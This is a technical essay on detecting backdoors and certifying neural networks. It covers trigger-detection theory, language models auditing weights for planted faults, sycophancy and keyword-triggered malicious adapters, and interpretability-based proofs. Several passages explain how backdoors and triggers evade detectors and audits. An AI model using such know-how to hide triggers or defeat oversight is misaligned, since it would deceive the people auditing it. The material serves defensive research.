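Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be harder than finding the behaviour it switches on. Similarly, someone reading a program's code can see what it does when given the right password without being able to work out the password. This matters for certification. If a specification forbids the behaviour outright, the developer needs to know only that the model has it, but a developer who wants to block the trigger has to know what the trigger is.

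### Which functions can be defended

Better detectors will not solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspector can find the hidden behaviour in some tampered networks, even with full access to their weights.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore study an easier task, in which the defender has a particular input and has to decide whether it is a trigger. They define success through a game about functions with yes-or-no outputs:

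1. The attacker chooses a source of random inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. A random draw from the source becomes the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class, which must differ from f at x* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to determine which.

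The defender also wins if the attacker can't find a suitable f*. A class is defendable if some strategy wins with high probability against every attacker.

Functions that output yes when a number is above some threshold are too inflexible to hide a trigger in. To change the output at x*, the attacker has to move the threshold past x*, which also changes the output for every input in between. If ε is 0.001, the attacker can do this only if x* is among the 0.1% of inputs just below the threshold or the 0.1% just above it. A random trigger falls there at most 0.2% of the time, so a defender who always answers "not a trigger" wins at least 99.9% of games.

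Christiano and colleagues generalise this using the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible pattern of answers. The threshold functions have VC dimension 1, because no threshold can give yes to the lower of two numbers and no to the higher. At best, a defender with unlimited computing power wins with a probability that falls below 1 in proportion to the VC dimension times ε, down to the one half that guessing gives. So the more flexible the class, the rarer a backdoor's effects must be for the defender to catch it.

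They also prove that an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that is efficiently learnable from examples. The defender learns a new function from the suspect function's outputs on random inputs, which rarely include one whose output the attacker changed. The defender repeats this several times, takes the majority vote of the learned functions on the input in question, and flags that input as a possible trigger if the suspect function's output differs from the vote.

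A defence can also exploit a function's structure. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If each test checks one random bit, a leaf 30 tests deep receives about one input in a billion. A tree with 1,000 leaves therefore sends fewer than one random input in a million to leaves that deep, so the defender can treat any input that reaches one as a likely trigger. This takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic.

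They prove that no efficient defence exists for circuits of moderate size, again under cryptographic assumptions. A ReLU network can imitate such circuits, so the positive results don't extend to neural networks in general. The game also gives the defender two advantages that an auditor approving a model before release lacks: the trigger is random, and the defender is given the input.

### Why detection can't certify that there is no trigger

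In the repository example, a network that the detector doesn't flag has a trigger with probability 6 in 7,926, or about 1 in 1,300. This resembles the probability bounds that can serve as certificates, but it holds only if we know how common triggers are and they are like the ones in the test. Attackers can choose different ones. Khilar's method went from perfect results to none when attackers adapted to it, so a clean result could mean that there is no trigger or that someone has hidden one well.

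Individual scores can mislead even when nobody tries to evade the detector. Kabra and colleagues show a suspicion score of −55.5 for a typical clean network and −56.5 for a tampered one, which makes the tampered network look slightly cleaner.

Even a reliable detector of planted triggers couldn't certify that a language model meets its specification, because a model with no trigger can still violate it when a user asks it to in plain words. These detectors also give a network the same score whatever the specification and control set are, so they can't be right for every control set in a case like the two-unit network, where the verdict depends on the control set.

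## Language models that read raw weights

Detectors that rely on weight statistics return a score or, at best, a suspicious token. A general-purpose language model could in principle also compare a network with a specification in ordinary English and explain where the two disagree. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT made this look possible in the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as rows of numbers and asked what each network had learned to do. They call reading, editing and writing weights directly in this way "weight-space programming".

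*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises the MIT team's results. With no tools and no list of candidates, Astra named the game that each of four small networks played: Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. It also identified whether each of three image generators drew circles, squares or triangles. In a further experiment, it identified the language that each of three text models had learned, although the team had removed the layers that convert characters into numbers and back.

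Astra failed on the test that most resembles auditing a prompted model. Each pair contained two versions of a 270-million-weight language model, one of which had learned to agree with its user. Astra identified the sycophantic version in none of four attempts when it had only the weights. It succeeded for all three pairs once it could run the models on its own prompts and see their attention patterns, which show how much each token draws on each earlier one. The sycophancy appears only when the prompt contains the user's opinion, and running the model on such a prompt can show which tokens it draws on.

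### Reading or guessing

A correct answer doesn't prove that the language model used the weights. It might have guessed from the network's size, the wording of the prompt or the popularity of certain games. Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, therefore repeated the game experiment with a control in which they shuffled the numbers within each matrix. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named all four games in all three of their runs on the original networks, but their accuracy fell to chance on the shuffled ones. Shuffling preserves a network's shape and the numbers it contains, so these alone can't explain the earlier success. DeepSeek-V4-Pro guessed "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

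The opposite control changes the numbers but leaves the function alone. Some networks use the activation function tanh, which satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so for any unit

a · tanh(wx + b) = (−a) · tanh(−wx − b).

Flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight therefore doesn't change the output, and neither does reordering the units along with their connections. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, made both changes to two small networks that predict patients' risk of death. Astra found the same relationships as before and estimated their strengths at 2.44 and 1.71, compared with 2.35 and 1.72 for the original networks. Its answers evidently depended on the function the networks compute, not the arrangement of the weights.

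These controls show that the models extract real information from the weights, but much of it comes from the first layer. In the MIT experiment, the prompt explained which inputs represented the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, and each first-layer weight belonged to one square of a 10 × 10 board. A square where nothing ever appears has no influence on training, so its weights stay close to their small starting values. Goworek and colleagues credit the blogger Sean Goedecke with showing that a few lines of code can turn these weights into a heatmap. A person can easily spot the row where the Breakout paddle moves or the corridors of the Pac-Man maze on this heatmap.

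Astra was tested on networks trained on Whac-A-Mole and two custom games to see whether it reads more than the layout. It found the nine mole holes in every run, and it found the correct six in an earlier, briefly trained network that used only those. But it incorrectly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand there and choose the "do nothing" action. In another game, a spaceship fires at a falling asteroid, and Astra never identified the ship as the source of the shots. An audit would need to catch this sort of behaviour, since knowing where a network has learned that objects appear doesn't tell the auditor how it will respond to them.

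Kundu found by accident that a model can also get the right answer from a network's shape. Kundu trained networks on four standard control tasks and padded them all to eight inputs and four outputs so that the shape wouldn't reveal the task. But one of the four, a moon-landing game called LunarLander, naturally has that shape, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. Kundu then tried ten inputs and five outputs, which turned out to match another benchmark, and Claude named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts. In this second version, Claude was right all seven times that it mentioned padding or unused inputs and wrong all 21 times that it didn't.

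In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) describes Claude as combining local arithmetic with prior knowledge of famous datasets. For example, Claude correctly inferred from a network's stored values that it had trained for about three steps. Many networks store running estimates of how much their internal signals vary, which start at 1 and by default keep 90% of their old value at each training step. This network's estimates were near 0.9³ = 0.729.

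Claude's interpretations were much less reliable. CIFAR-10 is a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, with vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the other six. Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 and gave Claude the weights. Claude found the new grouping but named the classes in their usual order, so it called automobile and truck "deer" and "horse". It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. When given a network that sorts satellite photographs into types of land with 99.57% accuracy, Claude described it as a classifier of animal photographs and labelled the output for trees "frog".

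Most of Ahmed's experiments were single runs, and nobody could easily follow 125,000 weights by hand in one reply. Claude often admitted that it had examined only a sample of the middle layers. Still, the frog error is a bad sign for certification, because an auditor who can show that a signal favours output 4, but is wrong about what output 4 means, can't tell whether the network meets its specification.

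### An audit against a written protocol

The audit of radiotherapy networks by Nusrat and Nusrat is the most direct test of whether a language model can certify a network from its weights. It used an exact specification, so there was no doubt about what the networks should do. A planning request must go to a physicist if it breaks any of four rules, which concern the hot spot, the jaw, the spinal cord and missing anatomical structures. Otherwise it goes straight to automated planning. The main networks had eight inputs, two layers of 16 ReLU units and 433 weights.

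The networks learned the planted faults from their training data. Twelve each learned to ignore one of four rules, with three networks for each rule. Another three let through requests that broke the spinal-cord rule by up to 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose. The last three had a trigger, a control input that switched off a safety rule. A request with a missing structure should always go to a physicist, but these networks learned to let it through if the volume to be irradiated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

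Claude Opus 5.5 received the protocol and the weights but had no tools and could not run code. It had to determine whether the network followed the protocol for every request within stated ranges, describe any violations and repair them with as few changes as possible. Nusrat and Nusrat checked its claims on about 420,000 requests. In a separate comparison, Claude did not see the weights but could submit up to 150 test requests of its own design.

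| Networks | From the weights | From up to 150 test requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore one rule | 12 of 12 diagnosed | 4 of 4 diagnosed |
| Shifted cord threshold | 3 of 3 diagnosed | 1 of 1 diagnosed |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 diagnosed | 1 of 3 diagnosed |
| No planted fault | 2 of 5 cleared, plus 1 tentatively | 1 of 1 cleared |

Claude diagnosed 16 of the 18 faulty networks from their weights, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 97%. To see how much Claude could have guessed, Nusrat and Nusrat gave it the protocol without the weights. In all three attempts, it named the jaw rule as the most likely problem and predicted an error in the wrong direction. With the weights, it correctly named the other three rules in all nine networks that ignored them, so it can't have been guessing from the protocol.

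However, all 15 of the ignored rules and shifted thresholds left a mark on individual units. A network that ignores a rule tends to have weak weights on the inputs used only by that rule, and a simple measure of their size found all 12 ignored rules. The shifted threshold takes slightly more algebra. The network divides doses by 10, so a unit that compares the lowest achievable cord dose with the requested limit, using weights w and −w and a bias b, switches on when

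w · (lowest dose − limit)/10 + b > 0.

The switch-on point is therefore a gap of −10b/w gray, which is 2.5 gray when w = 2 and b = −0.5. In the three shifted networks, the first such unit switched on at a gap of 2.5 to 2.7 gray. In every other network that had such a unit, the first switched on at 0.03 gray or less. Claude did this calculation in its answers. Nusrat and Nusrat chose both statistics knowing what faults they had planted, whereas Claude had to decide for itself what to look for. That is an advantage of using Claude, but it doesn't show that Claude could find a fault spread across many units.

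Claude's repairs removed all 16 faults it had diagnosed, usually by changing about three weights, and 14 of the repairs didn't make any correct decision wrong in the tests. But several used very large weights, and every repair with weights of 100,000 or more failed in 16-bit arithmetic, which many systems use for speed. In most of those cases, the score overflowed and the network sent every request to automated planning, including all the dangerous ones.

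### Why clearing a healthy network matters

Claude did worse on the five networks without a planted fault. It cleared two without prompting, after 16 and 38 minutes. It cleared a third only when its time ran out and the researchers demanded an answer, and it called that answer "a tentative reading of the weights, not a checked result". It reported a nonexistent fault in the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. The conditions weren't quite equal, because a safety filter in the interface interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks but only one of the 23 audits of networks with an ignored rule or shifted threshold.

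Nusrat and Nusrat rightly regard this as the most important result for approving clinical models. An auditor can report a fault after finding one kind of request that the network gets wrong, but can certify the network only by ruling out errors on every request. A hospital that accepted only Claude's unprompted clearances would have rejected three of the five healthy networks. If it had instead accepted every network in which Claude found no fault, it would have approved one of the three trigger networks, which Claude reported as following the protocol.

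So Claude's approval is weak evidence against a trigger. Claude approved one of three networks with a trigger and, counting the tentative answer, three of five healthy ones. The samples are tiny, but in them a healthy network was less than twice as likely to be approved as one with a trigger. Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. Claude reported a fault in one healthy network, and its "repair" changed two weights and made 2,018 correct decisions wrong.

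Four of the five healthy networks also violated the protocol, making between one and seven errors each on the test requests. Claude cleared two networks without prompting, and one of them came from a pair that made five and seven errors. An error rate of about one in 60,000 or 80,000 may be acceptable in practice, but Claude had to say whether the network followed the protocol for *every* request, so the correct answer for that network was no.

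An audit can find one fault and miss another. Four early networks ignored the jaw rule, as intended, but they had also learned to let through about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure, a fault that nobody planted. Claude diagnosed the jaw-rule fault in all four networks but missed the other one each time.

Ordinary testing was better at finding faults. Nusrat and Nusrat turned the protocol into code and compared its decisions with those of all 21 main networks on 399,528 requests, which took 0.4 seconds. They left out the requests sampled specially around the trigger. The trigger networks still made at least 354 errors each, and the healthy ones made at most three. This works because the network has only eight inputs and the trigger isn't very rare. About 1 in 400 of their random requests has a missing structure and a volume in the trigger's range, whereas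 a two-word trigger in a language model is far rarer.

### Planted behaviour in language models

Kundu repeated the sycophancy test and got a much better result than the MIT team. Claude Opus 5.5 examined three pairs of models, twice each. It could do calculations on the weights in Python but could not run the models, and it identified the sycophantic model all six times.

Claude did so by studying the attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that copy information from some tokens to others. The weights determine what a head copies from any token it attends to. Claude calculated how strongly each head would copy an answer label such as "A" or "3". In one model of each pair, the later heads copied these labels far more strongly, and Claude reasoned that a sycophantic model has to repeat the label the user suggested.

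Kundu is cautious about this success. The method depended on giving Claude the vocabulary and the table that converts tokens into numbers, which Astra may not have had. Half of the training data also used short answer labels, which the sycophantic models learned to copy from the user, so their sycophancy was unusually visible in the weights. Claude named the same head in both runs on each pair, and with only three pairs, the chance of guessing all of them correctly is one in eight. The heads that Claude named from the weights also failed Kundu's test of whether they attended much more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model. When Claude could see attention patterns, it again got all six runs right, and every head it named passed the test.

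To test whether Astra could detect hidden triggers, Goworek and colleagues trained language models with 190 million weights, some of which responded with gibberish when a particular keyword appeared. Astra received the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as text files and had to say which was poisoned, without being able to run code. It was right in all ten runs when the poisoned examples had been present throughout training, and in seven of ten when they appeared only in extra training at the end. Random guessing would get at least seven right 17% of the time, and the researchers don't count that result as good evidence of ability.

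Even the perfect score is weaker evidence of Astra's ability than it appears. Astra found that certain rare tokens had trained values in one model and untouched starting values in the other, and it took these tokens for the trigger. They probably came from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. An attacker whose hidden response used only common words might leave no such clue. Astra also usually concluded, wrongly, that the model with extra training had learned to stop writing early.

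The researchers then trained four adapters for another small language model. Two gave the model harmless personalities, such as a gloomy one, and two made it lie constantly or run a scam. Given one adapter of each kind, Astra picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would do that well about 1% of the time. But when the malicious adapter misbehaved only after a keyword, Astra was right in 13 of 32 cases at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, no better than chance. It did not identify the keyword or the behaviour in any of those 64 runs.

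This comparison is the most discouraging for anyone who wants to certify a model whose input can switch its behaviour. An adapter that always lies affects nearly every answer, so training it probably changes the weights broadly, while one triggered by a keyword can behave normally on almost every input. In all these tests, Astra also had a guarantee that exactly one of two models was bad, whereas an auditor usually has a single model and no such guarantee.

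### Whether the auditor needs the weights

Liu and Yang asked whether Astra's ability comes from reading weights or from calculating. They trained networks on simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage and planted an unusual relationship in most of the networks. In some, the risk of death started to rise when a laboratory value passed 6, and in others it rose only when two laboratory values were both high. Astra had to write a simple formula that behaved like the network. It succeeded if the formula contained the planted effect in the right direction and with at least half its strength.

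| Weights in the network | No tools | Calculator and weights | Calculator and predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | Not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without tools, Astra became unreliable when networks had a few thousand weights. It said it couldn't do all the arithmetic, so it calculated how the network responds to small changes around a typical patient. Every laboratory value for that patient was 5, and the slope there reveals little about a risk that starts to rise at 6. With a calculator, Astra succeeded in all 39 runs, including some on network sizes left out of the table. It did equally well when it couldn't see the weights and the calculator gave it only the network's predictions.

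Astra also found a more realistic fault, in a network that Liu and Yang trained on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65. With a calculator, it identified this group in all six runs, including three without the weights. A short script that tried combinations of characteristics found the group in under a second, though it put the age boundary at 70. The script's designers had an advantage because they knew roughly what to look for.

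This result is strong evidence that Astra doesn't need access to the weights to succeed at these audits, but weaker evidence about audits in general. The biased group contained about 4% of patients, and the laboratory threshold affected many more, so sensible queries to such a network will reveal the effect. Queries would probably miss a rare trigger, but Liu and Yang didn't plant one, so there is still a case for examining weights.

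Liu and Yang also found that the instructions strongly affected how often Astra declined a task. Under a one-sentence default instruction, it declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, typically because the request was ambiguous. For example, whether a group's predicted risk is "lower than its other characteristics imply" depends on the standard of comparison, which the request did not specify. When told to choose a reasonable interpretation and continue, Astra declined none of 24 tasks. That is an improvement for a rough audit, but a certificate needs an exact specification, so for that purpose the ambiguity was a valid reason to decline.

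### Networks that a language model wrote

The most exact result in this line of work came from translating the Breakout network into programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 tested game states. Goworek and colleagues let the two translating models analyse the weights with Python, and both found the same strategy. Two units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Neither model found any connection to the bricks, because the network does not use them.

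Astra designed the network around this plan, so its weights are very different from those of a trained network. Astra used only six of the 32 units in the first layer, and the large weights into the second layer make that layer's units behave like on/off switches. A network that learned the game by trial and error has small values in nearly all its weights, and its units don't have such clearly separate jobs. The successful translation therefore isn't evidence that a language model could translate a trained network of the same size.

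Even when a network is tidy, a claim that a program is equivalent to it must state which boards the claim covers. Programs translated from Astra's network match it even on boards that could never occur in the game, because the network's switches are always fully on or fully off. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a Breakout network with smaller weights, and rules can reproduce that network exactly only on boards that can occur in a real game.

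Having language models write networks works best when the task already has a short program, which limits its use as a way to avoid unreadable networks. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, without showing it any images, and its attempts averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of every digit gives 82%, and training a network of the same size gives 97%. Writing weights does work for the games, but the programs the models wrote scored higher than their networks, so there is little practical reason to prefer the networks.

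### The dispute over the ability

The first application the MIT team suggested was finding a model's hidden problems without running it, which is attractive because running a dangerous model can be risky. Supporters can also point to rapid progress in the Turing Institute's tests, where Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, while Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, got 28 of 29 right. Goworek and colleagues add that a model that reads weights could be useful without being better than a human expert, because research on the insides of language models involves much repetitive inspection.

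Kundu's experiments provide some of the best evidence for this view. Claude studied the middle layers of three text models with about 7 million weights each and looked for attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it last time. In all 15 runs, its list included the correct head, and every head it listed scored higher than every head it left out when Kundu ran the full model. Without being given a method, Claude used one that researchers had published in 2021. But when asked what language the models had learned, it said "English" all 15 times, although one had learned Python code and another romanised Japanese.

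Critics think the phrase "reading weights" covers too many different activities. According to Goworek and colleagues, the programmer Matthew Honnibal objected that only three of the MIT experiments used raw weights alone, while every experiment on a language model used Python and some also ran the model. The most publicised result, a large improvement in a small model's mathematics score, came from an edit that Astra made after running the model on practice problems. Kundu obtained a similar improvement with Claude, but about a third of it came from a change that only made the model's choice of words more random, which helped because the original model tended to get stuck repeating itself.

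Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, has a milder criticism: he thinks Astra probably has these abilities only because it learned from earlier experiments by humans, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. Ahmed's frog and Kundu's copying heads both fit this explanation. Claude does well when a network resembles something researchers have already described, and it tends to force unfamiliar networks into familiar categories.

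On the present evidence, the critics are right that most of these successes come from the first layer, recognisable patterns or calculation. But language models improved at this task within a single year, so much better readers may still emerge. Progress will help more with finding faults than with certifying their absence. Anyone can check a reported fault by running the network on the request in question, but nobody can check a report of no faults this way, so the model would also have to supply a proof.

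## Turning a reverse-engineered mechanism into a proof

If researchers know what algorithm a network runs, they may be able to write a proof that covers many inputs with one argument. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out such algorithms from a network's weights and internal signals. Their accounts usually combine algebra that holds for every input with claims they have checked only on chosen data, and a proof can't rest on those claims.

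### Reading a mechanism from the weights

An attention head's two steps, scoring tokens and copying from them, depend on products of weight matrices. Let E be the table that gives each token its vector, one row per token, and let U be the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each possible output. In a network with one attention layer, and leaving position aside, the product

E Q Kᵀ Eᵀ

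has a row for each possible current token and a column for each token it might attend to. The entries are the attention scores before scaling. The product E V O U, where V and O carry information into and out of the head, shows how much attending to each token raises or lowers every output. Anyone can compute both tables from the weights, and they hold for every input. In deeper networks they are incomplete, because later layers receive vectors that earlier layers have computed from the whole context.

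Ordinary layers are harder to treat this way because the activation function interrupts the algebra. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) and Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, therefore study bilinear layers, which multiply two weighted sums of the same input:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Each output is a quadratic expression, and a standard technique called eigendecomposition rewrites it as a weighted sum of squares. For example, if one sum picks out a data input x and the other a control input c, the output is

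cx = ¼(x + c)² − ¼(x − c)².

The same identity lets a programmable interpreter multiply two signals with fixed weights. Here, an inspector can recover the identity from the weights and learn how c scales x for all values of c and x.

Pearce and colleagues found that a few interpretable terms often dominate these sums in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. The algebra covers every input to the layer, but dropping the small terms introduces an error that depends on the input. Stacking layers also makes the expressions grow quickly, reaching degree eight after three layers. Transformers also have softmax attention between these layers.

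Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights of an ordinary trained network into mechanisms. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduces a method that searches for components that add up to the network's weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. The paper argues that singular value decomposition can't find these mechanisms, because it works on one layer at a time and can't separate mechanisms with overlapping directions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) presents a version of the search that takes less compute and is less sensitive to its settings.

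In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then applied the idea to a complete four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They split each matrix into rank-one pieces. For each training text, they searched for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unnecessary pieces, and training favoured pieces that preserved the output despite this removal. They understood the result well enough to change the model's predictions about emotions by editing its weights by hand.

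The pieces and a remainder add up to the original weights, so their sum computes the same function on every input. The claims about which pieces matter are weaker, because they are based on particular texts and the search can't try every removal. A piece that mattered only for a trigger missing from those texts would always look unnecessary.

Another option is to train networks that are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most weights to zero during training, leaving about 1 in 1,000 in their sparsest models. For each of 20 small Python tasks, they then looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. *Individual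 Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain many of the remaining weights individually, which is not true of ordinary models, though one weight can serve several circuits. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models for the same ability.

Gao and colleagues tested their circuits on examples of the chosen tasks, but one circuit also let them predict failures outside those examples. This circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the context and comparing the average with a threshold. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among ten, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a short flat one. It did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The model also made the opposite mistake when an earlier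 comment contained unmatched brackets. The comment was in effect a control input, and none of the task's examples had included such a comment.

### Proving that a transformer finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turned an account of a reverse-engineered mechanism into a theorem. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no ReLU layers, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

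The two attention tables show that a number's attention score rises steadily with its size and hardly depends on the current token. After scaling, each increase of 1 in the number adds about 1.24 to the score, which multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The head then copies what it attends to. If the input is 60, 59, 59, 59, the 60 receives about 53% of the attention and the three 59s share the rest.

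The simplest proof doesn't use the mechanism. It runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs.

Knowing the architecture shortens the proof considerably. Suppose the network prefers some wrong answer to the right one. The wrong answer's lead is

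lead = s + (Σ aᵢvᵢ) / (Σ aᵢ),

where aᵢ is the positive attention weight of token i before normalisation, vᵢ measures how far that token favours the wrong answer, and s is the contribution of the last token through the skip connection. Multiplying by Σ aᵢ shows that the lead is positive exactly when

Σ aᵢ(s + vᵢ) > 0.

If we ignore position, each token adds its own term to this sum. We can keep the largest number and the last number, and replace the others with whichever of them has the biggest term. This can't lower the sum, so if the network got the original input wrong, it gets the new one wrong too. For example, if it fails on 60, 12, 7, 30, it must also fail on 60, 12, 12, 30 or on 60, 7, 7, 30. So we only need to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues deal with position by assuming the least favourable order. Their proof takes about 34 million operations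 and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. The network's actual accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher, because it gets some inputs right that the proof can't confirm.

Even shorter proofs don't check every combination of three numbers. They group all the numbers well below the largest, assume the worst case for that group, and bound different parts of the network separately. Adding separate bounds can give a total far below the true value. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts y, with y between 0 and 10. Their total effect is zero, but bounding each part alone only shows that the total is at least −10. Moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the bounds closes much of this gap, and in one proof it raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

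| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention table and the skip connection | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| The same, with the cheapest bounds on what the simplifications leave out | 2^21 | 28.3% |

At this size the last three proofs take about the same amount of computation, and their differences matter only as the vocabulary and the network grow. Proofs of the same type also tended to give better guarantees for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely, which supports the idea that proofs can be used to grade explanations.

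These guarantees are lower bounds on the share of inputs a network gets right. Each network gets roughly 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong on average, so no sound method could certify that a typical one is right on every input.

### Why small leftovers ruin long proofs

An explanation rarely accounts for every number in the weights, and a proof has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. In the 151 transformers, the attention table is almost entirely one rank-one piece, whose singular value averages about 7,800, compared with 13 for the next. But computing the whole table means multiplying four matrices, which the shortest proofs are designed to avoid. Gross and colleagues instead removed the largest pieces from each matrix and bounded the product of what remained.

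In one network, this remainder changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Multiplying the leftover matrices and bounding the product by its largest singular value gives a limit of about 10.7. Bounding each matrix separately and multiplying the bounds gives about 43. Raising a token's number by 1 changes the score difference by about 7, so the remainder's actual effect is at most about a quarter of that. The bound of 43, which takes the least computation, allows an error as large as raising the number by about 6, so it can't rule out that the network attends more to 54 than to 60. For cruder simplifications of the same matrices, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee useless.

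Larger networks make this worse in two ways. A wider layer adds up more errors. If 1,000 connections each contribute an error of 0.01 in an unknown direction, the worst total is 10, though independent random errors would typically total about 0.3. Deeper networks also pass errors on. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses the rule

εₗ ≤ K · εₗ₋₁ + new error in layer l,

where εₗ bounds the error after layer l and K is the layer's Lipschitz constant. If K is 2 and each layer adds 0.01, the bound reaches 10.2 after ten layers. Bound propagation, which computes ranges layer by layer, has the same difficulty. Real errors often cancel, but a proof can use that only if someone can show why they cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists.

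### Attempts to extend the method

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that learn how two shuffles of five objects combine. Their proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times as fast as checking all 14,400 pairs. Proofs based on explanations from two earlier studies gave no useful guarantee, which revealed gaps in those explanations that the usual experiments had missed.

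The checking program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A false explanation can make this minimum lower, but never higher than the true accuracy. A language model could therefore safely propose the explanations, because the auditor would have to trust only the checker.

Earlier accounts of networks that do modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) left the ReLU layers unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains one such layer as approximating an integral by a sum over many units. Wu and colleagues note that this explanation leads to error bounds computable in linear time.

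In all this work, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to generate one from a crosscoder, a tool that learns to describe the activations in many layers with a shared set of features. The resulting bounds are informative for single ReLU layers but too loose to guarantee anything about complete language models, including a story-writing model with 33 million weights. Much of the error arises because the proof represents the input to each unit by its strongest feature, which on average accounted for only 30% of the total. Changing the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80% but made its reconstruction of the activations about 20% worse.

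### Including the control input in the proof

An account of a network under one prompt describes only the effective function for that prompt. Suppose researchers study the two-unit network only at c = 0. Unit B is off for every x, so freezing it at its average value changes nothing, and they correctly conclude that unit A alone computes the output. At c = 1, unit A is off and unit B computes the output. The researchers could turn their finding into a proof for c = 0, but the proof wouldn't apply to any setting that switches unit B on.

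A proof that covers every setting of c has to include the weights applied to c. The two-unit network has only two such weights, so the proof that y stays between 0 and 5 for every c from 0 to 1 is barely longer than a proof for a single setting.

The number-sorting transformers could switch behaviour almost as simply if the last token were an instruction, either "largest" or "smallest". The attention table already has a row for each possible last token, so the scores could rise with the number in the "largest" row and fall in the "smallest" row. A proof could check both rows with about twice the computation needed for one.

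A proof about a language model would have to cover the countless ways to word an instruction and account for the layers that combine its tokens. If an auditor could show that every prompt in the control set produces one of ten internal signals, to within a small error, ten further proofs would cover the rest of the network. But that error would add to the errors that later layers can amplify, and the crosscoder bounds are already uninformative for a complete model much smaller than current assistants.

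Switching is also hard to handle in a proof that follows one feature per unit, because a control input often works by combining with the data inside a unit, as c and x do in unit A. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports early evidence of significant interactions between features in models with planted triggers. These interactions may help detectors, but they are also likely to make the proof loosest for such models, where it is most needed.

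### Estimates that presume independence

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might estimate what the leftovers typically do instead of assuming the worst. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has built its research programme around this idea. A heuristic explanation treats quantities as independent unless someone gives a reason why they aren't. For the 1,000 errors above, it would estimate a total of around 0.3, compared with a worst case of 10. The estimate isn't a bound, because the errors might still line up.

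The presumption of independence can fail badly for gates. Suppose a gate is 1 for one prompt in a thousand and 0 otherwise, and the signal it multiplies averages 1. If the two are independent, their product averages 0.001. But if the signal is 1,000 when the gate is 1 and 0 otherwise, both the signal and the product average 1. A trigger could produce this pattern. Adding the correlation to the explanation would correct the estimate, but someone has to find the correlation first.

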